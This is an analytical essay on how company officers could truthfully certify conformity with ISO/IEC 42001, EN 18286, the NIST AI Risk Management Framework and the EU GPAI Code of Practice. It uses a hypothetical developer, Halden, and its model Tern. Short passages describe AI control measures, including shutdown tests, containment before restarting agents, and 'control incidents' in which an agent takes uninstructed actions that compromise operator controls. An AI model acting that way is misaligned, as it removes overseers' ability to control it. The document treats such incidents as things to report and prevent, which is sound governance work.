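The EU could have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard and cited it under the AI Act, but it asked for a new standard instead. The fullest explanation is in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house research service. The brief calls ISO/IEC 42001 "not aligned in objectives and approach" with the Act.

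Their main objection is that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. These interests often coincide, since a company that harms people may lose customers or face lawsuits. But applicants whom Ashdown's software wrongly rejects will probably never find out, so the mistakes may cost Ashdown little. A risk assessment built around the company's objectives could rank these mistakes as minor, even though they are serious for the applicants.

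The researchers also objected that international standards focus on organisations, while the Act regulates AI systems in much the same way as other products. The JRC wanted the European standards to require providers to test whether their safeguards work, using suitable measures and thresholds.

The brief states that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's official position, but the Commission's AI Office had reached a similar view in May 2024, according to Adam Leon Smith's post on the draft European standard, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Smith adds that a harmonised standard may not allow arbitrary decisions by the provider, such as selecting from a list of controls. "Arbitrary" is a little unfair to ISO/IEC 42001, which requires providers to justify their choices. Letting them choose is still a legal problem, because two companies could earn the same presumption of conformity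 with very different safeguards.

*EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026) compares ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. The table shows some of its results alongside the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, whose clause numbers differ from those in the published version.

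| Duty in Article 17(1) | What ISO/IEC 42001 offers | Clause in the draft of EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act | Nothing equivalent | 4.4 |
| Design controls and testing for each system | Requirements for processes, and optional controls | 8.3 and 8.4 |
| Data management | Optional controls | 8.5 |
| Monitoring systems after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | 9.4 |
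| Reporting serious incidents to authorities | Nothing equivalent | 9.5 |
| Communicating with authorities | Nothing equivalent | 7.3 |

Naderi and colleagues work for BSI, which sells certification and training and so has an interest in persuading companies that they need another standard. The gaps they identify are still plausible. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 includes a control on telling users about incidents, which is different from reporting a serious incident to a public authority.

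Companies that already follow ISO/IEC 42001 will not have to start again. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap between the two standards as high for leadership, planning, support and internal review. CEN-CENELEC's draft *prEN 18286* (2025) marks its clauses on top management, policy and objectives as modified versions of text from ISO/IEC 42001, and it reproduces one passage, on keeping records of failures and corrections, without changes.

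### What EN 18286 adds

The biggest change is in the meaning of "quality", which in ISO 9001 includes meeting customers' expectations but in the draft of EN 18286 means meeting the legal requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. If Ashdown's software unlawfully disadvantages some applicants, it is not a quality product in this sense, even if its customers are satisfied.

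The draft also requires a provider to list the AI systems its quality management system covers. For each essential requirement that applies to a system, such as human oversight or cybersecurity, the provider must choose a way of complying. It can follow a harmonised standard the Commission has cited, technical rules the Commission has adopted, another standard or a solution of its own. If it chooses another standard or its own solution, it must justify the choice and document "objective evidence" that the system meets the requirement. ISO/IEC 42001 does not link each safeguard to a particular legal duty in this way.

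Several other parts of the draft would help an officer who has to sign a certificate:

- The provider must give one specific role responsibility for overseeing risk management and approving safeguards.
- The provider can outsource work but remains responsible for it.
- If one system fails to meet a requirement, the provider must check whether similar failures exist elsewhere.
- If an investigation of a serious incident finds the quality management system inadequate, the provider must review it without waiting for the next scheduled review.

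The draft recommends consulting people whom a system may affect and permits providers to set up a channel for reporting concerns, but a company can conform without doing either. An officer should mention either practice in a certificate only if the company adopted it.

EN 18286 leaves the provider a good deal of discretion. No general standard can set one error rate for every sector, so Ashdown would still propose its own. But it would have to show that this rate meets the Act's requirements, and an authority could reject it. Under ISO/IEC 42001, Ashdown could justify the rate by its own criteria.

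### What the EU's citation covers

CEN-CENELEC approved EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation. EN 18286 was the first harmonised standard to support the AI Act.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, the announcement of the standard, declared: "This standard changes everything." Its legal effect is much narrower than that. The presumption of conformity covers only two parts of the Act:

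- **Article 17(1)**, which lists the elements of a quality management system. They include a compliance strategy, procedures for design, testing and data management, incident reporting, record-keeping and clear responsibilities.
- **The first sentence of Article 11(1)**, under which a provider must draw up technical documentation before placing a high-risk system on the market or putting it into service, and keep it up to date.

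Article 11(1) also requires the documentation to demonstrate the system's compliance and contain specified information. The presumption doesn't extend to those requirements, so it covers whether the file exists and is kept up to date, but not whether its contents are good enough.

It also leaves out the requirements that matter most for a system's safety, those in Articles 9 to 15 on risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. EN 18286 creates no presumption for any of them, apart from that one sentence on documentation. The committee is preparing separate standards on most of these subjects. Even within Article 17(1), the draft's coverage table applied the presumption for including risk management only if the provider's risk management system complied with Article 9.

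Article 17(2), on adapting the quality management system to the provider's size, was not covered in the draft either. The draft's table did include Article 72, on monitoring systems after they are sold, which the cited version does not cover. Officers and their lawyers should work from the published standard and the Commission's decision, even though the draft is easy to find online.

Suppose Ashdown meets EN 18286 in full, but an authority discovers that its software rejects older applicants far more often than equally qualified younger ones. The presumption helps Ashdown show that it had procedures for testing and managing data, but not that the training data was suitable or the software accurate enough. The authority could accept all of Ashdown's claims about its procedures and still find that the product breaks the Act.

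A lawyer might also question whether the presumption covers Article 17. In its June 2025 standardisation request, the European Commission described Article 40 as creating a presumption of conformity with Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17. Regulators will probably follow the Commission's later decision to cite the standard for Article 17(1), but a court could still read the Act differently. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so anyone relying on the presumption should first check the current wording of Article 40. Drafters in other jurisdictions can avoid the problem by naming management duties in the presumption.

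Companies have some time to prepare. Naderi and colleagues give 2 December 2027 as the start date for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III to the Act, including hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside assessment under EU safety law, such as many medical devices.

They also wrongly state that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment, an error that favours a company that sells assessments. Smith explains that providers of most high-risk systems can assess themselves, while some biometric systems need a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out assessments. For Ashdown, a conformity certificate for EN 18286 would be optional.

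Ashdown would still have to issue an EU declaration of conformity, stating that its product complies with the Act. Someone must sign it with their name and position. This resembles an executive certification, but the Act's fines fall on the provider, not the signatory. The declaration is also much broader than a claim to meet EN 18286, because it covers all the requirements for the product, not just the management system.

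### Why it does not cover general-purpose models

EN 18286 was not written for frontier models, though a developer might want to use it for them because it is the only AI management standard with a presumption of conformity under the Act. The Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. Article 17 applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the Commission left the duties on general-purpose models out of its request for standards.

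Some of the draft's wording obscures this limit. Its definition of "provider" comes from the Act and includes companies that develop general-purpose models, and the document is addressed to AI system providers of any "size, nature or location". The published scope, reproduced in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, is clearer. It describes the standard as "primarily intended" for organisations that place high-risk systems on the market or put them into service.

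Companies without high-risk systems may follow EN 18286 voluntarily, but they would gain less. Naderi and colleagues estimate that an auditor could fully assess about 47 per cent of the clauses for such a company, and another 37 per cent after reinterpreting them. The remaining 16 per cent depend on legal duties that the company does not have. Because the standard defines quality as meeting legal requirements, Naderi and colleagues warn that certified "quality" would mean almost nothing in these cases. The percentages are one certification body's judgement, but the warning follows from the standard's definition of quality.

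A frontier developer can still fall under the standard through a product. The JRC wanted the standards to work for high-risk systems that contain general-purpose models. If Halden sold a hiring tool built on Tern under its own name, it would be the provider of a high-risk system and would need a quality management system for the tool. If Ashdown built the tool instead, Ashdown would be the provider and would have to manage Halden as a supplier. In either case, the examination would concern the use of Tern in hiring and would not show whether Tern could help someone build a weapon or attack a hospital network.

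### Statements an officer could truthfully sign

An officer should not certify that a company "is ISO 42001 compliant", because that phrase leaves out the edition, the period and products covered, and the controls that the company excluded. A claim to have met every requirement for a whole year is also likely to be false, because internal audits regularly find small failures. Clause 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 exists because its drafters expected such failures. The certificate should list them, including any that the company has since corrected.

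If the facts support it, a Halden officer could sign this statement under ISO/IEC 42001:

> "From 1 January to 31 December 2027, Halden's AI management system met every requirement in clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001:2023 for the products and activities listed in Schedule 1, except for the failures listed in Schedule 2. With the same exceptions, Halden operated every control marked as applicable in its statement of applicability, attached as Schedule 3. Schedule 4 contains the risk criteria that Halden set for itself."

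The statement for EN 18286 needs an additional limit. In the draft, top management must ensure that the quality management system achieves its intended results, and the system counts as effective only when the AI systems within it also meet the applicable requirements. A prosecutor could argue that an officer who certifies full conformity has also certified that every product complies with the law. If the legislature wants officers to certify that as well, it should ask for it in a separate statement with its own evidence. An officer certifying only the management system for Halden's hiring tool could sign this:

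> "On 1 March 2028, Halden's quality management system for the high-risk AI systems listed in Schedule 1 met every requirement of EN 18286:2026 for procedures, responsibilities and records, except for the failures listed in Schedule 2. Schedule 3 lists the measures and evidence Halden relies on for Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act. This statement does not certify that those measures are sufficient, and it does not cover any general-purpose AI model."

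## Certifying against the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST wrote its AI Risk Management Framework as advice, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 contain requirements that a company can fail to meet. An officer can truthfully describe how a company uses the framework, but an investigator would find very little to disprove in a bare claim that the company "complies with NIST."

### Four functions and 72 outcomes

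The central part of the framework, the Core, divides risk management into four functions. Each function is divided into categories and then subcategories, which describe outcomes such as "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) contains 19 categories and 72 subcategories. The examples again come from Halden AI and its model, Tern.

| Function | Purpose | Categories | Subcategories | Example |
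|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policies, responsibilities and a culture of managing risk | 6 | 19 | Halden names the executive who decides on releases |
| Map | Work out what a system is for and whom it could harm | 5 | 18 | Staff record that criminals might use Tern for cyberattacks |
| Measure | Test and monitor the system for those risks | 4 | 22 | Testers find out how well Tern can attack a network |
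| Manage | Decide what to do about the risks, and respond to incidents | 4 | 13 | Halden adds safeguards or delays the release |

NIST warns that the Core's actions "do not constitute a checklist". Companies may apply some subcategories and omit others. The Core uses the mandatory "shall" only once, in an example of a rule a company might write for its own system.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is "intended to be voluntary" and "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear. NIST expects organisations to follow any limits set by law or by their industry and, where there are none, to define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves. A legislature could therefore set its own limit without contradicting the framework.

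The framework's nearest thing to a prohibition is in its introductory part, outside the 72 subcategories. If a system presents unacceptable risks, for example because "catastrophic risks are present", NIST advises companies to stop developing and deploying it until they can manage those risks sufficiently. NIST doesn't say how likely a catastrophe has to be for the risk to count as present.

A company can also write a profile, which applies the framework to a particular setting. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* bases each profile on the user's own requirements, risk tolerance and resources. If Halden wrote a profile for Tern, an officer who certified that Halden had followed it would be measuring the company against a document it wrote itself.

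### Three subcategories as certified claims

Some subcategories are much easier to certify than others. Under Measure 2.1, a company documents its test sets, metrics and testing tools. An officer could certify that "Halden's records identify every test set, metric and tool that staff used to evaluate the release version of Tern." One undocumented test would make the statement false. It is easy to certify because an inspector can count the test sets and check whether records of them exist. But like any claim about what staff did, it would stay true however weak the tests were.

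Under Measure 2.6, which is more ambitious, the company demonstrates that the system it is about to deploy is safe and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". Whether anyone can disprove this depends on how Halden wrote its tolerance. If Halden wrote that it has "a low appetite for cyber risk", no test result could show that Tern exceeded it. If Halden wrote instead that Tern must complete no more than 2 of 20 simulated network attacks, an officer can certify that the release version completed one, and an investigator can repeat the exercise. But Halden could also have set the limit at 18, so the company decides how demanding the claim is as well as whether it can be disproved.

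Govern 4.1 is even less specific. It calls for policies and practices that foster a "critical thinking and safety-first mindset". A single training day would count, so almost any company could honestly sign this. A drafter could substitute a checkable statement, such as "everyone on the release team completed the course in Schedule 1", but the requirement would then be the drafter's rather than NIST's.

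Individual words elsewhere in the Core have the same effect. Under Measure 3.2, companies "consider" ways of tracking risks that are hard to measure. The same verb made part of Senate Bill 1047's certificate nearly impossible to falsify. Measure 1.3 calls for internal experts "and/or" independent assessors, so a company can satisfy it without involving anyone from outside.

Drafters can repair some of this by breaking a broad outcome into specific checks. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) divides each of the EU's legal duties into parts and attaches checks to each part, separating controls (checks on how people work) from tests (checks on how the system behaves). One check for human oversight confirms that an operator can take control of the system at any time. Manage 2.4, on mechanisms for deactivating a system that misbehaves, would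 benefit from similar treatment. "On 3 March, staff shut down every running copy of Tern within ten minutes" is a stronger claim than "Halden has a shutdown mechanism" because it could be disproved using the system's logs.

### What "aligned with NIST" would have to mean

NIST doesn't run a certification scheme for the framework, and the Core contains no pass mark, so nobody can hold an official NIST certificate of conformity. A consultancy can sell its own certificate of alignment, but it first has to decide which subcategories count and what evidence is enough, and another consultancy could decide differently.

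A 2026 discussion draft in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have the government license outside organisations to audit large frontier developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that these auditors would assess whether a developer complied with the act and whether its precautions were adequate. They would examine the developer's own framework, not its adherence to NIST's guidelines, which would remain voluntary.

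Without an official scheme, a law that uses the phrase "aligned with" needs to define it. A workable definition would require the company to list the subcategories it applies, describe what staff do under each, and explain why it left out the rest. This resembles the statement of applicability in ISO/IEC 42001.

The Texas wording, "substantially complies", is also a problem because a court can't decide whether compliance is substantial without knowing what full compliance would be. Counting subcategories is a poor method, since a company could apply 71 of the 72 and omit Measure 2.6, which covers whether the system is safe. The law should name the subcategories that no company may omit.

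Using such a definition, a Halden officer could sign this:

> "During 2027, Halden applied 41 subcategories of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, version 1.0, to Tern. Schedule 1 lists them. Staff carried out the practices described there, except where Schedule 2 lists a failure. Schedule 3 gives Halden's reasons for not applying the other 31 subcategories. Schedule 4 contains the risk tolerances Halden set for itself."

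An investigator could disprove this statement, but mainly by checking what staff did against Schedule 1, which lists Halden's own promises under NIST's headings.

The version number matters because NIST is revising version 1.0. The White House told the agency in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, as NIST notes on its website. Govern 3, which covers workforce diversity, will probably change or disappear. An officer who certified "alignment with NIST" without naming a version could have to argue about which text applied.

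### How far an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate helps

NIST publishes crosswalks, which are tables that match parts of its framework with parts of other documents, including ISO/IEC 42001. A match means only that two passages deal with the same subject, and their wording can still differ substantially. It therefore doesn't prove that a company with a conformity certificate for the other document is also aligned with NIST's framework.

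| NIST subcategory | Related part of ISO/IEC 42001 | What a conformity certificate would show |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1.5: determine and document risk tolerances | Clause 6, risk criteria | Good evidence that the company has written criteria for the activities in the certificate's scope |
| Govern 2.1: document roles and make them clear to staff | Clause 5, responsibilities | Good evidence that the roles exist, and weaker evidence that staff understand them, since auditors interview only some people |
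| Govern 3.1: a diverse team informs decisions | Clause 7, competence | Evidence about qualifications, which doesn't settle whether the team is diverse |
| Measure 2.6: demonstrate that the system is safe and within the tolerance | Clause 8, carrying out risk assessments | Evidence that the company assesses risks, but not that Tern is within the limit |

The certificate is most useful for Govern, where both documents deal with how an organisation runs itself, and least useful for the parts of Measure that concern a particular model. An officer signing before a release most needs evidence for those parts, so Halden would have to add Tern's own test results.

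Applying the NIST framework doesn't guarantee conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 either. A company could apply all 72 subcategories of the framework's Core and still fail ISO/IEC 42001 because it had never held an internal audit, which the Core doesn't mention.

### Profiles for generative AI and critical infrastructure

NIST writes profiles too. It released the Generative AI Profile, the one Texas names in its statute, in July 2024. The Profile describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, weaknesses in information security, and "confabulation", NIST's word for confidently stated falsehoods. NIST suggests actions under each relevant subcategory, and some are fairly concrete, such as using red-teaming to find out whether a model could help someone attack other systems, for instance by writing malicious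 code.

That would have been good advice for Halden. An officer could certify that staff carried out this action on the release version of Tern, and the statement could be checked against the test log. The Profile is therefore a better source of certifiable statements than the Core alone. But it still lets the company choose which actions to take, and it doesn't set the level of performance in the red team's tests at which the company must hold a model back.

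The critical-infrastructure profile is at a much earlier stage. In April 2026, NIST's main *AI Risk Management Framework* page announced a concept note for a profile that will point infrastructure operators towards specific risk-management practices. At the end of September, NIST's *Super intelligence* topic page still listed only the concept note. Operators can use the note for planning, but no officer should certify conformity with it.

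### Guidance that is closer to a test

More specific guidance comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that evaluates advanced models. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump is campaigning to replace "AI" with "SI" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). The Center's guidance is still voluntary, but much of it concerns work that a company can show it has done, such as running a test or restarting a system after an incident.

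Two of the Center's documents deal with benchmark tests, which score a model on a fixed set of tasks. The first, NIST AI 800-2, covers how to run the tests, and the Center took comments on a draft until March 2026. NIST's announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The second, NIST AI 800-3, covers better statistical methods for analysing the scores, according to NIST's *New Report*.

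Suppose Tern completes 1 of 20 simulated attacks, a rate of 5 per cent, and the 20 are a random sample of the attacks that criminals might try. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for Tern's true success rate runs from about 0.1 to 25 per cent. The officer can safely certify the score, but a claim that Tern succeeds in fewer than one attack in ten would go well beyond the evidence.

In November 2026, the Center began consulting on a draft about "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February. An agreed method would be valuable because uplift is close to what the public wants to know about a model like Tern, which is whether it lets criminals do things they otherwise couldn't. For now, an officer could certify only that staff followed the draft.

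*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST's Center wrote with NSA and CISA, lists ten practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. One is to verify and strengthen containment before restarting an agent after an incident. An officer could certify that staff did this on a given date, and list the checks they made. The agencies also define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A certificate could require officers to list every such incident, although companies would argue about which actions were "significant".

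Security controls may be the easiest part to check. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported in May that NIST staff are preparing control overlays with the Center's help. These are sets of baseline security measures for particular kinds of AI system, and they are meant to accompany a cybersecurity profile for AI. The profile's preliminary draft gave no specific instructions for reaching its outcomes, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, so the overlays are likely to be more useful to an inspector.

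In July 2026 NIST also launched its own testing programme, which scores models on data their developers cannot see, so a company cannot train a model on the answers. This is an excellent feature for any test an officer has to certify. But PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* lists quantum science, genomics and public-safety video as the first subjects, so an officer could learn nothing from a good score about whether Tern can attack a hospital.

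### The case for the framework, and the trouble with proving a breach

Supporters can make a good case for using the framework anyway. It is free, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, so an officer, a prosecutor and an injured person can all read the same text. NIST developed it in public, with three workshops and comments on two drafts. A small company with one chatbot can use it as well as a frontier developer can. Several legislatures have cited it in statutes or bills, so lawyers and compliance staff know it.

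These are advantages when a court is judging whether a company was careful, because the court can look at everything the company did, and the framework gives both sides a shared list of subjects to argue about. NIST also describes the framework as "measurable" when presenting it. That is harder to accept, because NIST acknowledges in the framework a "lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" for risk and trustworthiness.

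The framework's flexibility becomes a serious problem once a prosecutor has to prove that a certificate is false. Suppose Ruth Amadi, Halden's chief executive, certified before Tern's release that "Halden aligns with the NIST framework". According to the test log, staff ran the cyberattack tests on an earlier version. The prosecutor points to Measure 2.6, which refers to "the AI system to be deployed". Halden's lawyers reply that the company never selected Measure 2.6, and that NIST lets users apply the functions "as best suits their needs". They add that even if Halden did select it, the January results and the engineers' judgement were a sufficient demonstration of safety. The framework does not clearly rule out any of these answers.

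A legislature that likes the framework can use it as a list of subjects and write the requirements itself, such as testing the release version against a written limit.

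## Certifying against the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Of the three candidates, only the Code of Practice was drafted with frontier models in mind. Under the AI Act (current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), the EU presumes that a model has the capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in several US laws.

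The Code's Safety and Security chapter sets deadlines in days and weeks, so an investigator can sometimes disprove an officer's claim to have followed it by checking a date. The chapter doesn't set a limit on how dangerous a model may be.

### From framework to incident report

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments. The first is to adopt a Safety and Security Framework, the company's own rulebook for assessing and reducing systemic risk, which the company then applies to each model. An inspector could confirm some of the steps from records, but others depend mostly on the company's judgement.

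| Step | Concrete act or deadline | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Approve it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. Give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. Reassess it at least every 12 months. | What makes it "state-of-the-art" |
| Risk identification | Include four named risks | Which other risks are systemic, and how many scenarios to write |
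| Risk analysis | Test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be | Which tests to run. The estimate can be a single word, such as "moderate". |
| Acceptance | Define measurable risk tiers for the four named risks. Proceed only if the risks are acceptable. | Where each tier begins, and how large a safety margin to leave |
| Mitigations | Put in place the listed security measures, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives | Which safeguards against misuse are "appropriate" |
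| Model Report | Give it to the AI Office by the release date. Update it at least every six months for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions. | How to justify the decision to release |
| Outside evaluation | Have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless an exception applies | Whom to choose |
| Incident reporting | Send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident | Whether the harm is "serious" |

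The four named risks are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. A company has to assess all four, even if it thinks one is far-fetched.

The acceptance step matters most for a certificate. Halden would need to define tiers by what the model can do, rather than state only that it has "a low appetite for cyber risk". For example, a model might be in the first tier if it completes no more than 2 of 20 simulated network attacks, and in the second if it completes more. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. Halden must explain why a first-tier model is acceptable. It must also leave a margin for error, since testers may miss some of what the model can do and criminals may get round its safeguards.

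As under the NIST framework, Halden could still set its threshold at 18 attacks. It would have to defend that choice to the AI Office, which sees Halden's own framework in full, but it would not break any numerical rule.

Two phrases in the chapter can lead anyone signing a certificate to claim more than they intend. Samwald and colleagues define "best practice" as whatever providers of these models accept as the best available method, and "state of the art" as research and technology that go beyond it. An officer who certifies that the company ran "state-of-the-art" evaluations is therefore claiming that they were better than the methods its competitors accept, some of which may be unpublished. Early drafts of Senate Bill 1047 had a similar problem. Naming the tests and leaving the reader to judge them would be safer.

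Security is the most detailed part of the chapter. The listed measures include encrypting stored model parameters, checking at least every six months who has access to them, and running background checks on staff who might get access. A company must also name the attackers it is defending against, including at least non-state groups comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It does not have to include foreign intelligence services, so if an officer certifies that the company "met its security goal", readers need to see the goal to know whether it covers those services.

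### The exceptions to outside evaluation

A company can release a model without an outside evaluation in two situations.

The first exception applies when a provider has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The search must have started early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and the provider must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. An officer can certify the dates of the call and attach the replies.

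The second is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmark tests, apart from negligible differences, and the company must not foresee a materially different danger from it. A reference model has normally been through the full assessment, but any model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also qualify if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This is generous because some of those models never had an assessment of this kind. It is little help to a company releasing a new frontier model, which will usually outscore the older models.

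If Halden used either exception, its certificate should state which one. Otherwise, readers could easily assume that outsiders had tested Tern.

### What would have happened with Tern

Halden would find it harder to justify its outdated cyberattack tests under the Code than under the NIST framework. The Code requires a company to complete a full risk assessment before release, and allows it to reuse earlier work only if that work is "still appropriate". It is hard to argue that hacking tests are still appropriate when they predate a big improvement in hacking.

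Likewise, if further training after release would materially change a model's capabilities, the company must finish a new assessment and update the Model Report before making the changed version available. An officer who certified that Halden followed the chapter when it released Tern would probably have signed a false statement, and the test log would be the main evidence.

Halden would also have had to report the fatal attack on the hospital network in June. The deadline depends on the type of harm:

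- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Suppose Halden's security team finds evidence of this on 10 June, and the hospital restores its network a week later. Halden's lawyers could argue that the disruption was not irreversible and that the two-day limit never applied. Halden would still have had to report the cyberattack by 15 June. Officers should give the date staff learned of the model's involvement and the date of the report, and leave it to the regulator to decide whether the report was on time.

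### Who could sign for the company

Commitment 8 is about who in the company is responsible for systemic risk. It divides this responsibility into four parts. Samwald and colleagues describe one way of allocating them, and a company that adopts it, as appropriate for its risks, benefits from a presumption that it has met Measure 8.1. (This presumption is internal to the Code and has no effect on whether the company complied with the AI Act.)

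| Responsibility | Who would hold it | Suitability for signing a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of how the company manages risk | A board committee, such as the risk or audit committee, or another independent body | Could certify what it reviewed, but is remote from the testing |
| Ownership of the risks and of the response to incidents | The executives who run the risky work, such as the head of research or head of product | Know the model well, but often have the most to gain from releasing it |
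| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development | Well placed to certify which tests staff ran and what they found |
| Assurance to the board that the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar | Should be checking the certificate, which is difficult after signing it |

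Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements.

This gives a legislature a useful shortlist, but it doesn't identify one person. Several executives can share ownership of the risks, and none of them has to sign anything. A framework or Model Report is "confirmed" when it has the approvals required by the company's own procedures, which might mean a committee vote. If Tern's release went badly, the head of research and the head of product could each say the other had made the decision.

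A chief risk officer is probably the best person to certify the facts about testing, because the Code keeps that role separate from product development. But a chief risk officer may not have the power to stop a release. A law could therefore require separate statements from the chief risk officer and the chief executive, so that neither could put all the blame on the other. Halden's chief risk officer would certify which tests staff ran on which version, and Ruth Amadi, the chief executive, would certify that she had read the results and approved the release.

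The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, studies Commitment 8 and concentrates on Measure 8.1, where "the need for clarification is greatest". It interprets the measure by its wording, context and purpose, and applies general principles of EU law such as *effet utile*, which holds that a legal provision should be read so that it has practical effect. It then compares the measure with good practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a detailed checklist.

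Companies should find the checklist helpful, but the study doesn't amend the Code. If a legislature wants officers to certify against the checklist, it should name the checklist in the law. Working out what Measure 8.1 requires takes so much legal interpretation that "we complied with Commitment 8" is risky to sign. "Throughout 2027, the board's risk committee was responsible for overseeing systemic risk" is much safer, because an officer can check it against the committee's terms of reference.

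The rest of Commitment 8 is less suitable for certification. Measure 8.2 covers the people, money, information and computing power that a company gives to those responsible, and an officer could certify specific amounts. Under Measure 8.3, the company promotes a "healthy risk culture", and the suggested signs of one include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who report risks to the authorities. An officer can attach the survey results, but shouldn't certify that the culture is healthy.

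### No fine for the person who signs

None of these people would face a fine under the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine the provider, meaning the company, if it breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The same maximum fine applies if a company gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. Under Article 91, the people who legally represent the company must supply the answer, though its lawyers may do so instead. This identifies someone who speaks for the company, but the company still pays the fine.

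The duty that most resembles executive certification belongs to someone outside the company, the authorised representative that a provider based outside the EU must appoint in the EU. The representative must verify that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and fulfilled its duties under Articles 53 and 55. A representative with reason to believe that the provider is breaking the rules must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. This is a real check on the provider, but the representative cannot prevent a release, and Article 101 provides for fines only against providers.

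Directors may be liable under national company or criminal law for other reasons. But a legislature that wants an officer to face personal consequences for a false statement about the Code will have to create those consequences itself.

### What following the Code proves

Under Article 55, a company may "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate that it meets its legal duties on systemic risk. This is weaker than a presumption of conformity, but the two are easily confused. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), for example, states that compliance with the Code provides a presumption of conformity. Samwald and colleagues rule out treating adherence as "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The European Union settled the question in July 2026, when it amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Recital 41 of the Omnibus states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

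Suppose Halden follows every measure in the chapter, but the Commission concludes that its safeguards against cyberattacks were poor. The Commission treats Halden's adherence only as evidence to weigh along with everything else, and can still decide that Halden failed to mitigate a systemic risk.

A company can also breach the Code without breaching the AI Act. The Code gives a company five business days to send its approved framework to the AI Office, but the Act sets no such deadline. A company that sends it on the eighth day has broken its commitment and weakened its evidence of compliance, but it has not necessarily broken the law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) concludes that the Code "binds only its signatories", which slightly overstates the Code's force, since the fines are for breaches of the Act.

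An officer should therefore not treat "we followed the Code" and "we complied with Article 55" as the same claim.

Following the Code may also reduce a fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments made in a code of practice into account when it decides the amount. The Act doesn't guarantee a reduction, but a company that kept its commitments has a good argument for one, unlike a company that signed the Code and then ignored it.

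### Adequacy and "general validity"

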